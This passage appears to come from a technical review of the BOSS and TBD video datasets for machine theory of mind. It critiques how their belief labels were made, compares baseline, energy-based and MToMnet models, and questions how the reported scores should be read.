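The word "marker" can't be true or false, so it isn't a belief on its own. For the predictor, it could stand for several mental states. She may believe that her partner wants the marker, or she may intend to pick it up. She may also be guessing what his gesture refers to, as in charades, without enough confidence for the guess to count as a belief.

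The first reading probably fits best for most of the sequence. Under it, her label describes a belief about what another person wants, which is arguably more central to theory of mind than a belief about where an apple is. By the time she reaches for the marker, though, all the readings give the same label. Telling them apart would require a trial in which she knows what he wants but decides to give him something else, and the task has none.

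"Belief" fits the demonstrator less well, because he has read the instruction and doesn't have to infer what the task needs. If he says "marker", he is naming his goal, and if he says "magazine", he may just be naming the thing he is about to pick up. A model that predicts his label correctly has inferred what he is trying to communicate, which is useful for a robot but isn't the same as inferring what he believes.

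The predictor can be mistaken, as when she says "scissors", but this differs from the kind of mistake that the Sally-Anne test creates. Nobody in the BOSS task moves an object behind someone else's back, so it has no matched pairs of scenes in which one person misses a move and another sees it. A high score on BOSS could show that a model recognises what people are thinking of, including their wrong guesses, but not that it can keep track of what someone has failed to see.

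### TBD and its three kinds of event

TBD does include such scenes. In one video, a man puts a teddy bear on a desk and leaves the room. A second person hides the bear in a bag. When the man comes back and can't find the bear, he spreads his hands in confusion. The second person does the same, pretending to know nothing.

Fan and colleagues recorded 88 videos with 12 participants in seven scenarios. They told the participants what the task was and which kinds of nonverbal communication they could use, but didn't give them scripts. They divided the videos into three kinds of communication event. In No Communication, the two people do not interact socially. In Attention Following, one person observes what the other is attending to. Joint Attention, as they define it, also requires that both people intend to share their attention. Nearly half of the events are No Communication, about a third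 are Attention Following, and the remaining fifth are Joint Attention.

A depth camera filmed the room. Both participants wore glasses that recorded what was in front of them, but only one pair had an eye tracker. For the participant wearing the other pair, annotators could see which way the head was pointing but not exactly where the participant was looking. This matters in close cases, because people often look at one object while facing another.

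### The five minds

Fan and colleagues represent the beliefs of two people at each moment as five "minds". Two of these, $m^1$ and $m^2$, are what each person believes about the world. The two second-order minds are $m^{12}$, what person 1 thinks person 2 believes, and $m^{21}$, the reverse. The fifth, $m^c$, is the common mind. Fan and colleagues don't model deeper levels because, according to research they cite, people rarely reason more than one or two levels deep and rely on common ground instead.

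Each mind is a list of objects with their attributes, such as location, but the test labels describe how a mind changed. *Occur* means a person becomes aware of an object at some location, and *update* means they learn of a change in one of its attributes. *Disappear* means they lose track of the object, and *null* means no change. Here is how one might label a version of the apple scene, with the woman as person 1 and her partner as person 2.

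| What happens | Her belief, $m^1$ | His belief, $m^2$ | Her view of his, $m^{12}$ | His view of hers, $m^{21}$ | Common mind, $m^c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They look into the bag together and see an apple | occur | occur | occur | occur | occur |
| She goes out; he moves the apple to the drawer | null | update | null | null | null |
| He goes out; she comes in and finds the bag empty | disappear | null | null | null | null |
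| He returns, opens the drawer and points; she looks | occur | null | update | update | update |

Her belief is false from the second row until she opens the bag, and her label is *null* that whole time. The label means only that her belief hasn't changed, which is why the belief is false. To find out what she believes, one has to go back to the last change.

Some of these cells are debatable. When she finds the bag empty, she may immediately suspect that he took the apple, though only she knows whether she does. If she does, she no longer thinks that he believes the apple is in the bag, and $m^{12}$ should be *disappear*.

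The common mind is also awkward to label. On a strict reading, "the apple is in the bag" stops being common ground as soon as he moves it, because he no longer believes it. Fan and colleagues' annotators seem to have followed a simpler rule. In their published counts, the common mind changes only during Joint Attention, so it is labelled *null* for every secret move. This makes annotation easier, but it means the event label determines part of the belief label.

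The scheme works best when one person is wrong about what the other believes. Bortoletto and colleagues describe a TBD video in which a woman moves an apple from a backpack to a spot behind her laptop, thinking that her partner has left the room, but he is standing by the door and sees her do it. Both people's first-order beliefs change, and so does his belief about hers. Her belief about his doesn't change, because she thinks he still expects the apple to be in the backpack. Labels for first-order beliefs alone could not represent her mistake.

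Fan and colleagues counted 40 videos with first-order false beliefs and 13 with second-order ones, out of 88. The dataset also marks which individual beliefs are false. Fan and colleagues didn't use those marks to evaluate their own model, but Bortoletto and colleagues later did.

### How volunteers labelled TBD

Seven volunteers took what Fan and colleagues call "simple tutorials", then labelled the videos in Vatic, a video annotation program. They drew boxes around heads and objects, marked pointing gestures and communication events, and labelled the changes in all five minds for every object. They could watch the view from the room alongside the views from both pairs of glasses. At least one expert then checked the results.

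To label first-order beliefs, a volunteer has to decide whether a person noticed an event. The view from the person's glasses is very good evidence of what was in front of them, and the eye tracker, where there was one, adds where they were looking. Neither shows whether they noticed what was there. In one study, some radiologists looked directly at an image of a gorilla in a scan and did not report it. Any of these volunteers would have confidently labeled those radiologists as having noticed the gorilla.

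A volunteer who has just watched the second person hide the bear also has to ignore that knowledge when labeling what the man who left the room believes, which amounts to taking the Sally-Anne test. Adults pass easily in clear cases, but many cases here are less clear, such as a bag at the edge of someone's view.

The labels may also not match what participants believed because participants knew which kinds of communication they were supposed to perform. If the man who returns for the teddy bear has agreed on the scene with his partner, or has guessed what will happen when he leaves, he may know that the bear has moved. His spread hands would then express the belief of the character he is playing, and the volunteers' label would describe that belief instead of his own. A model could still learn something useful from performances like this, but they are probably easier to read than ordinary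 behaviour.

An oddity in the published counts suggests that the labels need more checking. Fan and colleagues define *disappear* as losing track of an object, which includes discovering that it is missing. Since 40 videos contain first-order false beliefs, one would expect many *disappear* labels, but there are only 15 in the two first-order minds combined. Perhaps most people in these videos never found out that they were wrong, or found the object at its new location first. Or perhaps the volunteers often labeled such discoveries as something else.

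Fan and colleagues write that perfect annotation of beliefs is impossible because beliefs are ambiguous. They want the labels to provide "a reasonable quantitative measurement" of how well a model performs. Whether the labels do so depends on how consistent they are.

### Self-report against outside judgement

The table compares the two datasets. They contain similar hours of interaction, but TBD has about a tenth as many videos as BOSS because Fan and colleagues count each interaction once, while Duan and colleagues count each view.

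| | BOSS | TBD |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 (ten pairs) | 12 |
| Settings | 15 contexts | 7 scenarios |
| Videos | 900, of which 300 are third-person | 88 |
| Frames | 347,490 | 109,331 |
| Length of interaction | about 64 minutes, if the frames cover three views | about 73 minutes |
| Label | object in mind, from 27 options | change in belief about an object, from 4 options, for each of five minds |
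| Who decides | the participant, by speaking | seven volunteers, checked by at least one expert |
| Mistakes people make | wrong guesses about a partner's aim | false beliefs about the world and about each other |

Participants can report thoughts that never show in their behavior, which an observer would miss. But an observer can label a participant's beliefs without interrupting the task. Observers can also label second-order beliefs, which would be hard to get by self-report because a participant can't mime a task while announcing every change in what she thinks her partner thinks.

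The labels in BOSS and TBD also contain different kinds of errors. A BOSS label may be late, or missing because the participant forgot to speak. These errors depend on the participant's habits and are very hard to predict from the video, so a low score on BOSS may partly reflect noise in the labels. Errors in TBD are likely to be more systematic. If the volunteers assume that whoever has an object in view knows where it is, a model can learn the same assumption and score well even on the labels that are wrong. A high score on TBD may therefore partly reflect agreement with the volunteers' assumption.

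Comparing annotators' labels would reveal some of this, but neither Duan and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues report how often annotators agreed. The omission is less serious for BOSS, because the participant chose the word and two annotators could differ only over what they heard and when. In TBD, the label depends entirely on the annotators' judgment. The expert's check can't replace a measure of agreement, since an expert who sees the volunteer's answer first may accept a doubtful one that she would not have given herself.

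Simple percentage agreement would not be enough, either, because *null* is by far the most common label in TBD. Suppose two volunteers each mark a change in 1% of frames, completely at random. They will agree on 98% of frames. van Groenestijn and colleagues use a statistic that corrects for this, Krippendorff's alpha, to compare the belief updates that different AI models predict:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

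$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The two random volunteers would have an alpha of about 0. If half of each volunteer's marks matched the other's, the volunteers would agree on 99% of frames, but alpha would be only 0.49. By the usual convention, an alpha below 0.67 is poor.

Van Groenestijn and colleagues also accept matches within a time margin when they calculate alpha. Without the margin, two volunteers who marked the same change three frames apart would count as disagreeing twice.

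Researchers could use BOSS to test outside judgement directly by showing annotators the silent videos, asking them which object each person has in mind, and comparing their answers with what the participants said. The result would indicate how much of the participants' thinking was visible in the videos. The blurred faces would put the annotators at the same disadvantage as a model.

### A label for every frame

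Every frame in both datasets has a label, which requires deciding what counts as a belief. Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs, which someone is thinking about at the moment, from standing beliefs, which a person holds even while asleep. The labels in BOSS are closer to occurrent beliefs, but they miss brief lapses in attention. If the predictor stops thinking about the marker for a moment to wonder what time it is, her label stays "marker" because she doesn't report the interruption. TBD deals with standing beliefs, so a long run of *null* is reasonable while someone attends to other things, although a volunteer can't see when a person forgets something.

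A single label per frame also can't record uncertainty. A predictor who is torn between the marker and the scissors must be labelled with one or the other, whereas ToMnet's agents could divide their probability between several squares. The label also can't record that she has ruled something out. When her partner shakes his head, she may form the belief "not the scissors", but that is not among the 27 options.

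van Groenestijn and colleagues avoid some of this by marking a belief only when it changes. Each of their entries gives an object, a location, a time, and whether the person thinks the object is there or thinks it is not. Someone who expected a box of crackers on the kitchen stove and sees that it isn't there gets a negative entry. They also say that an annotator shouldn't repeat a belief that stays the same, or add an entry each time the person walks past an irrelevant spot and the object isn't there.

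Marking only changes in belief also makes it easier to see how much evidence the labels are based on. If each BOSS participant named three objects per interaction, the labels on all 347,490 frames would come from about 1,800 spoken words.

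## How are models trained to predict these labels?

Each of those spoken words labels a long run of frames, and a model trained on BOSS has to output the right label for each person in every frame. Duan and colleagues built four baseline models for this task, all variations on one design.

### The BOSS baselines

The design begins with ResNet-34, a standard image network whose 34 layers turn a frame into a list of numbers. The other inputs (pose, gaze, the object boxes and the 27-by-27 matrix of which objects go together) are numbers already. Each of these passes through a fully connected layer (FC), in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The model then joins the results end to end, written $\Vert$, to describe frame $t$:

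$$\mathbf f_t = \text{ResNet}(x_t)\,\Vert\,\text{FC}(\text{pose}_t)\,\Vert\,\text{FC}(\text{gaze}_t)\,\Vert\,\text{FC}(\text{boxes}_t)\,\Vert\,\text{FC}(\text{matrix})$$

Two output layers take this list, one for each person, and each produces a probability for all 27 labels. Training minimises the cross-entropy, as it does for ToMnet's beliefs, here added up over both people:

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_t \big[\log P(y_{1,t}\mid \mathbf f_t) + \log P(y_{2,t}\mid \mathbf f_t)\big]$$

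The design does not separate one person's view of the scene from the other's. Both output layers take the same list as input and differ only in their learned weights. The plain version, which Duan and colleagues call CNN (short for convolutional neural network), also processes each frame separately, so it has no record of earlier gestures. For example, if the demonstrator drew circles over the magazine two seconds ago and is now standing still, the model cannot use the circles in its prediction.

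The other three versions can combine frames. Two add a recurrent network, a GRU in one and an LSTM in the other, which reads the frames in order and carries a running summary from one to the next. The third adds a convolution over time, which mixes each frame with its neighbours.

With all the inputs, the plain version scored 24.23%, compared with 3.70% for random choice, and the recurrent versions scored lower. This is odd, because in this task people act out their meaning over several seconds. But Duan and colleagues trained for only five epochs (passes through the training data), and a recurrent network may need longer to learn anything useful from the order of the frames.

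Bortoletto and colleagues later retrained all four versions for 300 epochs, and the ranking changed. The LSTM version reached 61.1%, the GRU version 52.7%, the plain version 43.8% and the convolution version 41.5%. So a memory of earlier frames helps, and 24.23% is a poor measure of how hard BOSS is.

### Parsing a TBD video

For TBD, Fan and colleagues specified the steps from pixels to labels rather than leaving a network to learn its own. They broke the problem down in stages, much as a grammarian parses a sentence into phrases and then into words.

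The parse of a video has six levels. The top level is the whole video, and the second is the changes in the five minds. The third is the communication events (No Communication, Attention Following or Joint Attention), the fourth is short segments of similar movement, and the fifth is single frames. The bottom level is the people and objects that detection software finds in each frame. In the apple scene, the frames in which both people lean over the bag form a segment of a Joint Attention event, which accounts for the *occur* label in all five minds.

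For each segment, the program also draws an attention graph, with a point for every person and object and a line wherever someone is attending to something.

A video has a huge number of possible parses. Fan and colleagues look for the most probable one, $pg^*$, given the detected people $H$ and objects $O$:

$$pg^* = \arg\max_{pg}\; P(H,O\mid pg)\,P(pg)$$

The prior $P(pg)$ measures how plausible a parse is in general, and the likelihood $P(H,O\mid pg)$ measures how well it fits this video. Each is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal E}$, where $\mathcal E$ is a sum of penalties called energies, so the most probable parse has the lowest total energy. Fan and colleagues use six energy terms, three in the prior and three in the likelihood.

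| Energy term | Part of | What makes it low |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Prior | The parse has few events for the length of the video |
| Event prior | Prior | Events follow each other, or happen together, as they often do in the dataset |
| Belief prior | Prior | Belief changes come in an order that is common for that kind of event |
| Composition | Likelihood | Movement is similar within each event and different between neighbouring events |
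| Event fit | Likelihood | A trained classifier gives the event's label a high probability, based on people's movements and attention |
| Belief fit | Likelihood | Another trained classifier gives each belief change a high probability |

The simplest term is the aggregation term, $\lambda_1 N_e/T$, where $N_e$ is the number of events, $T$ is the number of frames and $\lambda_1$ is a weight. The penalty for cutting a 300-frame video into 30 events is ten times the penalty for cutting it into three, which makes the program less likely to treat every small movement as a separate event. The belief prior also excludes sequences that make no sense under the labelling scheme, such as two *occur*s in a row for the same object.

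Because the energies are added, a prior can outweigh a classifier's output. Suppose the event classifier gives Joint Attention a probability of 0.6 and Attention Following 0.4, but in the dataset the preceding event is followed by Joint Attention 10% of the time and by Attention Following 30%. If both terms have a weight of 1, the energy of Joint Attention is $-\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.1 = 2.81$ and that of Attention Following is $-\ln 0.4 - \ln 0.3 = 2.12$, so the program chooses Attention Following, which has the lower energy.

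The belief-fit term matters most for theory of mind:

$$\mathcal E^{be} = -\frac{\lambda_9}{N_e}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_t \log p\big(\Delta M_{j,t+1}\mid g_{j,t+1},\, e_j,\, \{\Delta M_{j,t'}\}\big)$$

Here $\Delta M$ stands for the belief changes, $g$ for the attention graph, $e_j$ for the event and $T_j$ for its length. The last item in the brackets is the history of belief changes, which goes back only to the start of the current event, a surprising limit for a model of belief. When the woman finds the bag empty, the label is *disappear* because she saw the apple go into the bag before she left the room. The classifier has no access to that moment because it belongs to an earlier event, although a last-seen table would still hold the entry.

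### Searching for the best parse

The program can't try every parse, because even 20 segments can form labelled events in $3\times 4^{19}$ ways, or about 825 billion. Fan, Qiu and colleagues instead use a shortcut called beam search, which they describe in *Supplementary Material for Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos*. The program builds parses from the beginning of the video. At each step, it extends each partial parse with up to $m$ possible next events, calculates the probability of every result, and keeps only the best $n$. With $n=10$ and $m=6$, it would have to score at most 60 candidates per step. It may miss the best parse if the beginning of that parse scores too low to be kept.

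Fan and colleagues' algorithm infers events first and then beliefs, although they describe the inference as joint. It therefore carries any error in the event labels into the beliefs, and it can't use the beliefs to correct the events. The researchers train the two classifiers on human labels, then try different combinations of the weights $\lambda$ and keep the one with the smallest error.

### What 0.375 was better than

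The energy-based model scored a macro F1 of 0.375, averaged over the five minds. The best neural baseline, which combined features of the whole frame, features of the patch a person was looking at, and the history of its own predictions, scored 0.244.

The neural baselines were very weak. Changes are so rare in TBD that a program that ignored the video and always answered *null* would score about 0.249, slightly better than the best neural network. The energy-based model was clearly better than both.

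Fan and colleagues trained their model on labels for both beliefs and communication events, but gave the neural baselines only the belief labels. The extra labels probably explain some of the lead but not most of it, because the model still scored 0.328 when they assigned the event labels at random. Another baseline used the same movement features as the full model and scored only 0.242, so the features alone don't explain the lead either.

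Performance varies widely between labels, which the average doesn't show. Fan and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random example of a label above a random example of anything else. Guessing would give 0.5. For *update*, the areas run from 0.82 to 0.99 across the five minds, but for *occur* they run from 0.42 to 0.67. The model is poor at detecting when someone becomes aware of an object, which may involve only a glance, whereas an update often coincides with somebody visibly moving an object.

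### Using beliefs to summarise a video

Fan and colleagues also used the model to pick the frames that best summarise a video. They scored each frame by adding the probabilities of *occur* and *disappear*, reasoning that these mark significant changes in what people believe. Thirty-three non-experts watched the videos, compared the frames chosen by this method and by three existing summary programs, and picked the best set. They preferred the belief-based summaries by a significant margin.

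This is a sensible practical test, and a good summary of the teddy-bear video surely has to include the moment when the second person hides the bear. But the result is only indirect evidence about belief. The model is bad at recognising *occur*, which is half of what the frame score depends on. Fan and colleagues observe that the rival programs tended to choose clusters of similar frames, while theirs spread its choices over the whole video. People may have preferred its summaries for their better coverage. A set of evenly spaced frames would have tested this, but it was not among the alternatives.

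### MToMnet

MToMnet, which Bortoletto and colleagues published in 2024, goes back to learning from examples but gives each person a network of their own. Shared encoders process the context, meaning the video of the room, the object boxes and, on BOSS, the object matrix. A separate "MindNet" for each person $p$ processes that person's gaze and pose, and on TBD also the video from their glasses. It adds the shared context and passes everything through an LSTM:

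$$\mathbf x_p = \mathbf x_{\text{context}}\,\Vert\,\mathbf x_{\text{person }p},\qquad (\mathbf h_p,\mathbf c_p)=\text{LSTM}_p(\text{LN}(\mathbf x_p)),\qquad P(y\mid\mathbf x_p)=\text{softmax}(\text{FC}(\mathbf h_p))$$

LN rescales the numbers to a common range, and softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. The LSTM produces a hidden state $\mathbf h_p$, which the network uses to make its prediction, and a cell state $\mathbf c_p$, which serves as its longer-term memory. The LSTM processes each clip forwards and backwards, so the network can interpret earlier frames using later ones, which a robot watching people live would not yet have.

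On BOSS, each MindNet outputs one of the 27 labels. On TBD, the model receives five-frame clips and outputs one of the four kinds of change for each mind. Person 1's network predicts $m^1$ and $m^{12}$, person 2's predicts $m^2$ and $m^{21}$, and both networks contribute to the prediction for the common mind. The loss is again cross-entropy.

The whole model has about 460,000 weights, while each of the BOSS baselines has more than 21 million. It trains on BOSS in under three hours, compared with 17 to 20 hours for the baselines.

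Up to this point the two MindNets work independently. Bortoletto and colleagues tried three ways of linking them and call these links "explicit" theory of mind.

**Re-ranking.** Each network makes its prediction, and the model multiplies the two sets of probabilities, after raising the person's own to the power $\tau$:

$$\tilde b_1=\arg\max_i P(y_i\mid \mathbf x_1)^{\tau}\,P(y_i\mid \mathbf x_2),\qquad \tilde b_2=\arg\max_i P(y_i\mid \mathbf x_2)^{\tau}\,P(y_i\mid \mathbf x_1)$$

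Bortoletto and colleagues set $\tau=2$. Suppose that, in the magazine task, the predictor's network assigns scissors the highest probability by a small margin, while the demonstrator's network assigns the marker a fairly high probability.

| Label | Predictor alone | Demonstrator alone | Predictor, re-ranked | Demonstrator, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | **0.50** | 0.20 | 0.50² × 0.20 = 0.050 | 0.20² × 0.50 = 0.020 |
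| Marker | 0.45 | **0.70** | 0.45² × 0.70 = **0.142** | 0.70² × 0.45 = **0.221** |
| Magazine | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05² × 0.10 = 0.0003 | 0.10² × 0.05 = 0.0005 |

The belief predicted for the predictor changes from scissors to marker. This change is right if she has already understood the gesture but wrong if she is still thinking of scissors, which is the kind of moment that makes the task interesting. $\tau$ would have to be about 12 to keep "scissors" in this example.

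The idea comes from research on language games, in which a speaker uses an internal model of the listener to choose between possible utterances. In that research, the second set of probabilities describes how the listener would respond to the speaker. In MToMnet, it is the prediction of the same label for another person, so the method makes the two predictions more alike.

**Exchanged states.** Each network combines its own hidden state with the other's memory before making a prediction:

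$$\mathbf z_1=\text{FC}(\mathbf h_1)\star \mathbf c_2,\qquad \mathbf z_2=\text{FC}(\mathbf h_2)\star \mathbf c_1$$

The star stands for one of four operations on the two lists: adding them, multiplying them, joining them end to end, or applying cross-attention, which weights the parts of one list by their relevance to the other.

**Common ground.** The model merges the two memories into one list, and both networks use it:

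$$\mathbf{cg}=\text{FC}(\mathbf c_1\,\Vert\,\mathbf c_2),\qquad \mathbf z_1=\text{FC}(\mathbf h_1)\star\mathbf{cg},\qquad \mathbf z_2=\text{FC}(\mathbf h_2)\star\mathbf{cg}$$

### How much the links helped

The table gives the scores, with the range over the four operations where there is a choice.

| Link | BOSS accuracy | TBD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 0.420 |
| Re-ranking | 0.659 | 0.405 |
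| Exchanged states | 0.318 to 0.713 | 0.401 to 0.488 |
| Common ground | 0.299 to 0.729 | 0.481 to 0.488 |

The best model on BOSS concatenates the common ground with each person's hidden state. It scores 7.6 percentage points higher than the unlinked model, a relative gain of 12%. On TBD, the same version scores 0.068 higher, a relative gain of 16%.

In their discussion, Bortoletto and colleagues put these gains at 19% and "up to 60%", but neither figure matches the gains calculated from their scores. Comparing 0.729 with the retrained LSTM baseline (0.611) instead of the unlinked model gives 19%. The 60% doesn't match any comparison of TBD averages with the unlinked model, though it is close to the gain they report on first-order false beliefs.

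The best linked version beat the unlinked model on BOSS with only about 2% more weights, so its size can't explain the gain. But adding a link doesn't always help. Three of the nine linked versions did worse than the unlinked model on BOSS, and the two that used cross-attention had less than half its accuracy. The operation used for the link mattered more than whether it used exchanged states or common ground.

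Even without a link between its two MindNets, MToMnet beat the best retrained baseline by 4.2 points. Some of this gain may come from keeping the two people's cues separate, since a version with a single MindNet scored about 0.61. Bortoletto and colleagues also re-extracted the object boxes that MToMnet used, but they found that better boxes did not help the older models.

### Can one compare 0.488 with 0.375?

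MToMnet's score of 0.488 on TBD is 30% higher than the energy-based model's 0.375, but the two scores come from different test sets. Fan and colleagues published the 0.375 after testing on 26 whole videos in which almost every label was *null*. In Bortoletto and colleagues' published counts for $m^1$ in their test set, *update* is more common than *null*, and *disappear* doesn't occur. Random guessing among the four labels would score about 0.18 on those clips, but the 0.103 listed for chance in their results comes from the older test.

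The way the University of Stuttgart researchers divided the data is also a concern. In their *TBD* code notes, they warn users to test with the same random seed they used for training, because another seed would divide the data differently and probably cause a data leak. Their counts add up to 4,082 training clips and 1,361 test clips, almost exactly three to one. Dividing individual clips at random would give that ratio, but dividing whole videos probably would not. Clips from the same video may therefore be in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the score.

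The versions of MToMnet can still be compared with each other because they used the same procedure, but the scores of 0.488 and 0.375 come from different tests.

### Where the gain on TBD comes from

The scores for the separate minds are more revealing than the average.

| Model | $m^1$ | $m^2$ | $m^{12}$ | $m^{21}$ | $m^c$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.276 | 0.473 | 0.313 | 0.473 | 0.566 | 0.420 |
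| Re-ranking | 0.442 | 0.313 | 0.425 | 0.385 | 0.459 | 0.405 |
| Exchanged states, cross-attention | 0.455 | 0.257 | 0.462 | 0.274 | 0.554 | 0.401 |
| Common ground, joined end to end | 0.477 | 0.460 | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.488 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from person 1's scores. Without a link, person 1's network scores poorly on both of its minds, and adding the common ground raises those scores to about the level of person 2's. Person 2's scores fall slightly. The score for the common mind, which one would expect the link to help most, rises by only 0.017, far less than the variation between training runs.

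With cross-attention, each person's predictions draw on the memory of the other person's network. This almost reverses the unlinked model's results, making person 1's predictions good and person 2's bad. It looks as though person 2's network has more useful information about both people, so any prediction that can draw on it does well.

One possible reason is that only one participant in each TBD pair wore an eye tracker, so one network may have had better data than the other. In that case, the link would pass on the better data, which is useful engineering but doesn't require either network to model what one person thinks about the other.

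### What is explicit about "explicit theory of mind"?

On TBD, the unlinked model already outputs second-order beliefs, meaning what one person thinks another believes. It learns them from the same labels and with the same loss as the linked versions. Bortoletto and colleagues describe this model as having no explicit theory of mind, but its second-order outputs are explicit theory of mind in the ordinary sense of the words. The links pass information between the two networks as a list of numbers with no assigned meaning.

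"Common ground" is also a loose name, because the merged list can include anything in either network's memory, even something only one person has seen. In the apple scene, the list could pass the partner's view of the drawer to the network that predicts the woman's belief, although that prediction should leave it out. The network may learn to ignore this information, but the design doesn't force it to.

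Bortoletto and colleagues plotted the hidden states of the two MindNets and found separate clusters, which they offer as evidence that each network captures something specific to its person. This evidence is weak, because two networks that start from different random weights would probably form separate clusters anyway. A better test would give each network its partner's memory from an unrelated video. If accuracy stayed the same, any benefit from the link could not come from information about the partner.

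Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, use "explicit" in a stricter sense. Their system tracks simulated pedestrians as they walk between 24 places, some of which a pedestrian may wrongly believe are closed. One part of the system outputs the pedestrian's preferences, and another outputs the probability that the pedestrian believes each place is open. A third part predicts the destination using only these outputs and the path so far. A researcher can therefore change a belief by hand and see how the prediction changes. In their tests, marking a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs lowered the predicted chance of the pedestrian going there, though "in a complex way".

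Editing a belief label in MToMnet would not change its other predictions, because no later step uses the labels. Still, an editable belief does not guarantee better predictions. When Doering and colleagues removed the belief part of their system, its accuracy in predicting destinations changed by less than one percentage point. They also had a simulator to supply the beliefs, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did for ToMnet.

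### Since 2024

No model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published score on BOSS or TBD, though researchers still cite the datasets. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, cites BOSS as earlier work on whether models can infer beliefs from social and visual cues. Doering and colleagues cite MToMnet as a demonstration of explicit belief prediction, but tested their own system only in simulation.

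The best published results on both datasets therefore still come from a network with fewer than half a million weights. General video-language models have improved a lot since then, but nobody seems to have reported their results on either dataset. For TBD, part of the reason may be that researchers have to request the recordings from Fan and colleagues.

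## What do the scores on BOSS and TBD measure?

That network, MToMnet, gets 72.9% of the labels right on BOSS and has a macro F1 of 0.488 on TBD. Bortoletto and colleagues published ablations for both datasets, but neither they nor Fan and colleagues published constant baselines. The constant baselines below are calculated from the published label counts.

### What the object boxes add on BOSS

Bortoletto and colleagues trained their best model on BOSS with different combinations of inputs. Each row of the table adds an input to the video, and the columns show which bounding boxes, if any, the model also received. "n/a" marks combinations without a published score.

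| Added to the video | No boxes | Original boxes | New boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.480 | 0.530 | 0.736 |
| Object matrix | 0.457 | 0.535 | 0.736 |
| Pose | 0.455 | n/a | n/a |
| Gaze | 0.462 | n/a | n/a |
| Pose and gaze | 0.478 | n/a | n/a |
| Pose, gaze and object matrix | n/a | 0.539 | 0.729 |

Without boxes, adding pose and gaze barely changes the accuracy. Adding the new boxes raises it by 25.6 percentage points. With those boxes, the other inputs don't improve accuracy, and the full model does very slightly worse than the one that receives only video and boxes.

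The boxes have to be accurate. Bortoletto and colleagues found the boxes supplied with BOSS "highly inaccurate" and extracted new ones with a standard object detector, which raised the full model's score from 0.539 to 0.729. Only the information about objects changed; the people, their gestures and the labels stayed the same.

MToMnet's lead over the older models on BOSS depends on better object detection. With the original boxes, it scores 0.539, while the retrained LSTM baseline scores 0.611 and, according to Bortoletto and colleagues, gained nothing from the new boxes. These figures contradict their claim that MToMnet does better than the older models even with the original boxes.

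The result for the object matrix is less interesting than it looks, because BOSS has a single matrix for the whole dataset. The model receives the same numbers with every frame, so they can't help it tell one video from another. A network can still use the labels to learn that markers go with magazines.

### How a list of objects narrows the answer

Boxes may help so much in inferring what someone is thinking because they show which objects are absent. Duan and colleagues put the rows of the box grid in the same order as the labels, and a row of zeros means that the object is absent, so a network can learn never to choose a label whose row is all zeros. If eight objects are in view and the right answer is among them, ruling out the absent objects is enough to raise the expected score of a random guess from 3.7% to 12.5%.

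A network can narrow the possibilities much further, because the objects on the demonstrator's table reveal the task. According to Duan and colleagues, each context has only two or three possible targets. Without looking at either person, a program could recognise the magazine and pick at random from the tools people had wanted with it in the training videos. It would be right between 33% and 50% of the time whenever a participant had one of the targets in mind.

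That range is only a rough guide to the whole dataset. Participants sometimes have nothing in mind, or something that isn't a target, which would lower the program's score. If one target is much more common than the others, always choosing it would raise the score. The range is still a much better point of comparison than chance, which is 3.7%. MToMnet scored 48.0% from video alone, and the four retrained baselines scored between 41.5% and 61.1%. A program that only recognises the context could reach most of these scores, even though they are all far above chance.

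MToMnet's image network is also much better suited to recognising a context than a gesture. It has three layers of filters, and its last step keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the frame. The output can show that something with the texture of a magazine cover is in view, but it contains hardly any information about where that object is or what a hand is doing next to it.

The model probably uses more than the context to reach 73.6% with good boxes. The boxes give the objects' positions as well as a list of them, and when the predictor picks up the marker, its box moves. A model that answers with whichever tool has just moved will be right from then on. This is a fair cue, but it arrives after the predictor has made up her mind. BOSS is interesting for the earlier frames, in which she is still thinking of scissors, and an average over all frames doesn't separate those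 from the later ones.

Bortoletto and colleagues don't report either of two simple experiments that would test what the scores measure. The first would replace every row of the grid with a 1 if the object is present and a 0 if it isn't, which keeps the list of objects but removes the movement. The second would score only the frames before anyone touches a tool.

### Familiar people, familiar tasks

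Duan and colleagues split the 300 interactions at random, with 60 in the test set. This correctly keeps the frames of each video together, but the same pairs of people and the same contexts appear both in the test set and outside it. Each of the 15 contexts has about 20 recordings and each of the ten pairs has about 30, so a random split should leave about 16 recordings of each context and 24 of each pair outside the test set. The totals suggest that every pair did every context twice. If so, for each test video, there is about an 80% chance that the other recording of the same pair in the same context is outside the test set.

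A model can therefore score well by remembering what people wanted in each context. It can also learn the habits of particular participants, such as how early they name an object. The test is reasonable for a robot that will work with the same colleagues on the same 15 tasks, but it gives little idea of how well the model would do with a new colleague or a new task.

A stricter split could keep the test set at its present size of 60 videos by holding out either two pairs or three contexts. Holding out contexts would be especially useful, since the model could no longer rely on having seen which tools people wanted in those contexts.

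Sixty videos is also a smaller sample than it sounds. If each participant named three objects per video, the 46,000 or so test labels come from about 360 spoken words. Treating each word as one independent answer, the standard error of a 73% score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73\times 0.27}{360}}\approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points. Differences between models on the same videos are somewhat more reliable than this, but the lower scores with pose or gaze alone (2.5 and 1.8 points below video alone) are no reason to think that those cues mislead the model. The gain from the new boxes is about ten times as large and is clearly real.

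Duan and colleagues tried to find out how much their models relied on the context by masking it in the training videos but leaving it visible in the test videos. A drop in accuracy could then come either from losing the context during training or from being tested on pictures unlike any in the training videos. Masking the context in the test videos as well would show how well a model can do with only the people and the tools.

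Duan and colleagues also did not report how well people do at the task, which makes MToMnet's score of 73% hard to interpret. Participants name objects late, so the best possible score is below 100%. If the delay were half a second, the ceiling might be about 82%, and 73% would be fairly close to it. But if people watching the same silent, blurred videos scored 50%, that would strongly suggest that the model was using something other than the participants' behaviour.

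### "Null" in TBD

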